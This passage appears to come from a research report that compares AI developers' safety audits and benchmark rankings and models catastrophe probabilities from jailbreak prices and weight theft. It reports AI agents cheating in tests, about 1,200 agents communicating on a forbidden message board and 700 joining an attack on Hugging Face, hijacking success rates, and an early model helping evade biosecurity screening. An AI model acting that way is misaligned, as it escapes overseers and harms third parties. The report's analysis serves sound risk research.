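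Zhang found that work on profiling attackers was scattered, and knew of no earlier attempt to standardise it across both hacking and weapons of mass destruction. A common set of categories would let developers compare the attackers they have in mind, but it would not show how many such people hold a model.

### Whether one developer is the least careful

The Future of Life Institute's report includes scores from four collections of safety tests for eight of the nine companies it covers, all but Meta. Stanford's HELM Safety covers harms such as violence, fraud and harassment, and its AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests across 314 categories of risk. TrustLLM tests truthfulness, privacy and fairness, among other things. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines six tests, including one for resistance to hijacking and one for lying under pressure. The table ranks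 the eight companies on each collection, with an equals sign for ties.

| Company | Overall audit | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 3= | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3= | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4= | 6= | 5= | 6 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3= | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 1 | 3= | 2 | 5 |
| xAI | 6 | 4= | 6= | 5= | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5= | 7 |
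| Mistral | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rank correlation with the audit | | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The audit and the tests therefore agree fairly well, but partly because the reviewers saw the test scores when they graded one of the six domains. The largest disagreements are in the middle of the rankings. Alibaba Cloud comes fifth in the audit but first on HELM Safety, while Google DeepMind comes third in the audit but joint sixth on AIR-Bench.

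Mistral is last in every column, which makes it the strongest candidate for the least careful developer. Other tests point to different developers. FAR.AI, which did not test Mistral, found that xAI's Grok 4.5 took the fewest resources to break of the four models it compared. The model that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests came from Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the forbidden message board and 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Four months later, OpenAI's newest public models had the lowest cheating rates of all.

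A company can do well on one measure and badly on another, as Z.ai does. It refused more of AIR-Bench's requests than any other company. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch report, lists the open-weight models of Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia among the worst for cheating. Z.ai also publishes its frontier weights, so anyone who downloads them can train the models to stop refusing.

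Rankings can also change within months. In March 2026, Gray Swan reported on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). By December, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to hijacking in Gray Swan's tests, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

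Faisal's figures for cheating show similar jumps within one company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. But the error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers nearly the whole gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so small differences in rank may be noise.

Over shorter periods, models seem steadier. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracked ten developers' models on 542 biology questions from 6 October to 5 November. Most results hardly changed, though one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%.

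The top of the audit has been fairly stable too. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the summer 2025 edition (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*) and has stayed ahead in both editions since. Lower down, xAI lost three places in six months, so the least careful developer is harder to identify than the most careful ones.

### If the parts of care do not go together

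Z.ai's case suggests that good safeguards, cautious release and restraint with agents need not come together. If the three were unrelated among nine developers, there would be a 1/81 chance (about 1%) that the same company was worst at all three, and a 56/81 chance (69%) that a different company was worst at each.

Correcting a single outlier would then remove only one route to catastrophe. If a regulator dealt with the company that had the weakest safeguards, another company could still publish its model's weights, and a third could still leave its agents unmonitored.

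Some catastrophes might require one holder to have several failings, and that combination is rarer when the failings are only weakly correlated. If the three parts of care always went together, one holder in ten would be in the worst tenth for all three, but if they were unrelated, only one in a thousand would be. A dozen developers would then probably include no such holder, while 10,000 downloaders would include about ten.

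Developers probably fall between these extremes. Anthropic and OpenAI do well in most of the comparisons, which suggests a common cause, such as money or attention to safety. Nobody has comparable figures for people who download or steal models.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The audit grades only rank companies, so any conversion from grades to risk that keeps the ranking fits them equally well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores different routes to catastrophe but does not treat the scores as calibrated probabilities. It also argues that misuse, misaligned systems, organisational failure and competition need not follow the same formula, so a single conversion may not work for all of them.

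*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fills the gap with expert judgement. Experts estimate how each level of a model's ability would change each number in a risk model, such as how often people attack or how often they succeed. The method follows the practice of the nuclear industry, but Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found that safety analyses of nuclear plants had significantly underestimated actual losses. In biology, Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also points out the difference between what tests of AI models measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

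A probability also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. California's definition starts at $1 billion of damage. The study of 272 experts raised its lower limit from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some estimates of the damage AI already does exceed $10 billion. Among the 99 nuclear events that Sornette and colleagues studied, losses at least ten times as large were about one-fifth as common. If AI losses followed the same pattern, moving the threshold from $1 billion to $100 billion would divide the probability by about 25.

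*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) offers one way to convert safety into probability, by treating a developer's safety, s, as the odds of avoiding a disaster. The chance of avoiding one is then s/(1 + s). If those odds were proportional to a company's audit score and the risks were small, doubling the score would halve the risk. Mistral would then account for 27% of the nine companies' summed risk, the largest share but well under half. Mistral's risk would exceed the other eight companies' combined risk only if each extra grade point divided a company's risk by about 75.

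FAR.AI's prices for breaking a model's safeguards can support either answer about whether the outlier dominates, depending on how price is converted to risk. One assumption is that halving the price doubles the risk, because cheaper attacks attract more attempts. Another is that risk is proportional to the share of attackers who can afford the price, with attackers' budgets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 to $1 million. The table gives each model's share of the summed risk, using prices of $58 for Grok 4.5, $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $14,000 for each of the two strongest models.

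| Conversion | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the price doubles the risk | 83% | 16% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Risk depends on how many can afford it | 37% | 31% | 16% | 16% |

Grok 4.5 creates most of the risk under the first conversion but not under the second. The second result could change, because $14,000 is only a lower limit. If nobody could break the two strongest models at any price, Grok 4.5's share of the risk would rise to 55%.

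The first conversion is more realistic if a cost of a few hundred dollars would deter most potential attackers, and the second if many of them belong to organised groups. Neither accounts for the better-protected models also being more capable, which makes a successful attack on them more damaging. Both conversions also cover only customers of the four services, not holders.

### What partial security of the weights achieves

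A developer's security can keep out ordinary criminals even if it can't stop a leading intelligence service. How much this lowers the total risk depends on whether the thieves it keeps out are more dangerous than those who still get in.

In this example, twenty groups want to steal a model. All of them succeed without good security, but only the most capable one succeeds against partial security. The table uses the independent rule and leaves out the risk from the developer itself.

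| Yearly risk from each of the 19 less capable thieves | Yearly risk from the capable thief | P if all twenty succeed | P if only the capable thief succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 13.6% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 5.9% | 5% |

In the first row, partial security removes about 95% of the risk because it stops nineteen of twenty equally dangerous holders. In the last row, it stops the same nineteen, but P falls by less than one percentage point because the remaining holder is a hundred times as dangerous as each of the others.

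Either pattern is plausible. An intelligence service may guard a stolen model closely, while a criminal gang might run agents without supervision. If so, partial security helps a great deal because it keeps out the worst holders. But a state might use the model for attacks larger than any gang could manage, and a secret programme has no outsiders to point out its mistakes.

The benefit also depends on the capable thief keeping the weights to itself. If it sells or publishes them, the other nineteen get the model too. If there is a 50% chance that this happens immediately, P in the first row is about 5%, and half of the improvement is lost.

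Other developers can also undo the benefit, though more slowly. If a comparable open-weight model appears after six months, the nineteen groups go without one for only half the year, and P in the first row is again about 5%. Three of the nine graded companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) had published the weights of their frontier models by June 2026, with no protection against retraining. Partial security therefore gains the most time for a developer whose model is far ahead of those three companies' models.

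A developer can also make a stolen copy less immediately useful by strengthening the model's trained refusals, which are copied with it, unlike the outer filters on the developer's servers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with those filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

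The public would have noticed no difference, because every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. But someone who had stolen the early weights could have used them for this purpose immediately, while a thief with the later weights would first have to get around the refusals or train them away. Like partial security, the refusals would delay an amateur more than an intelligence service.
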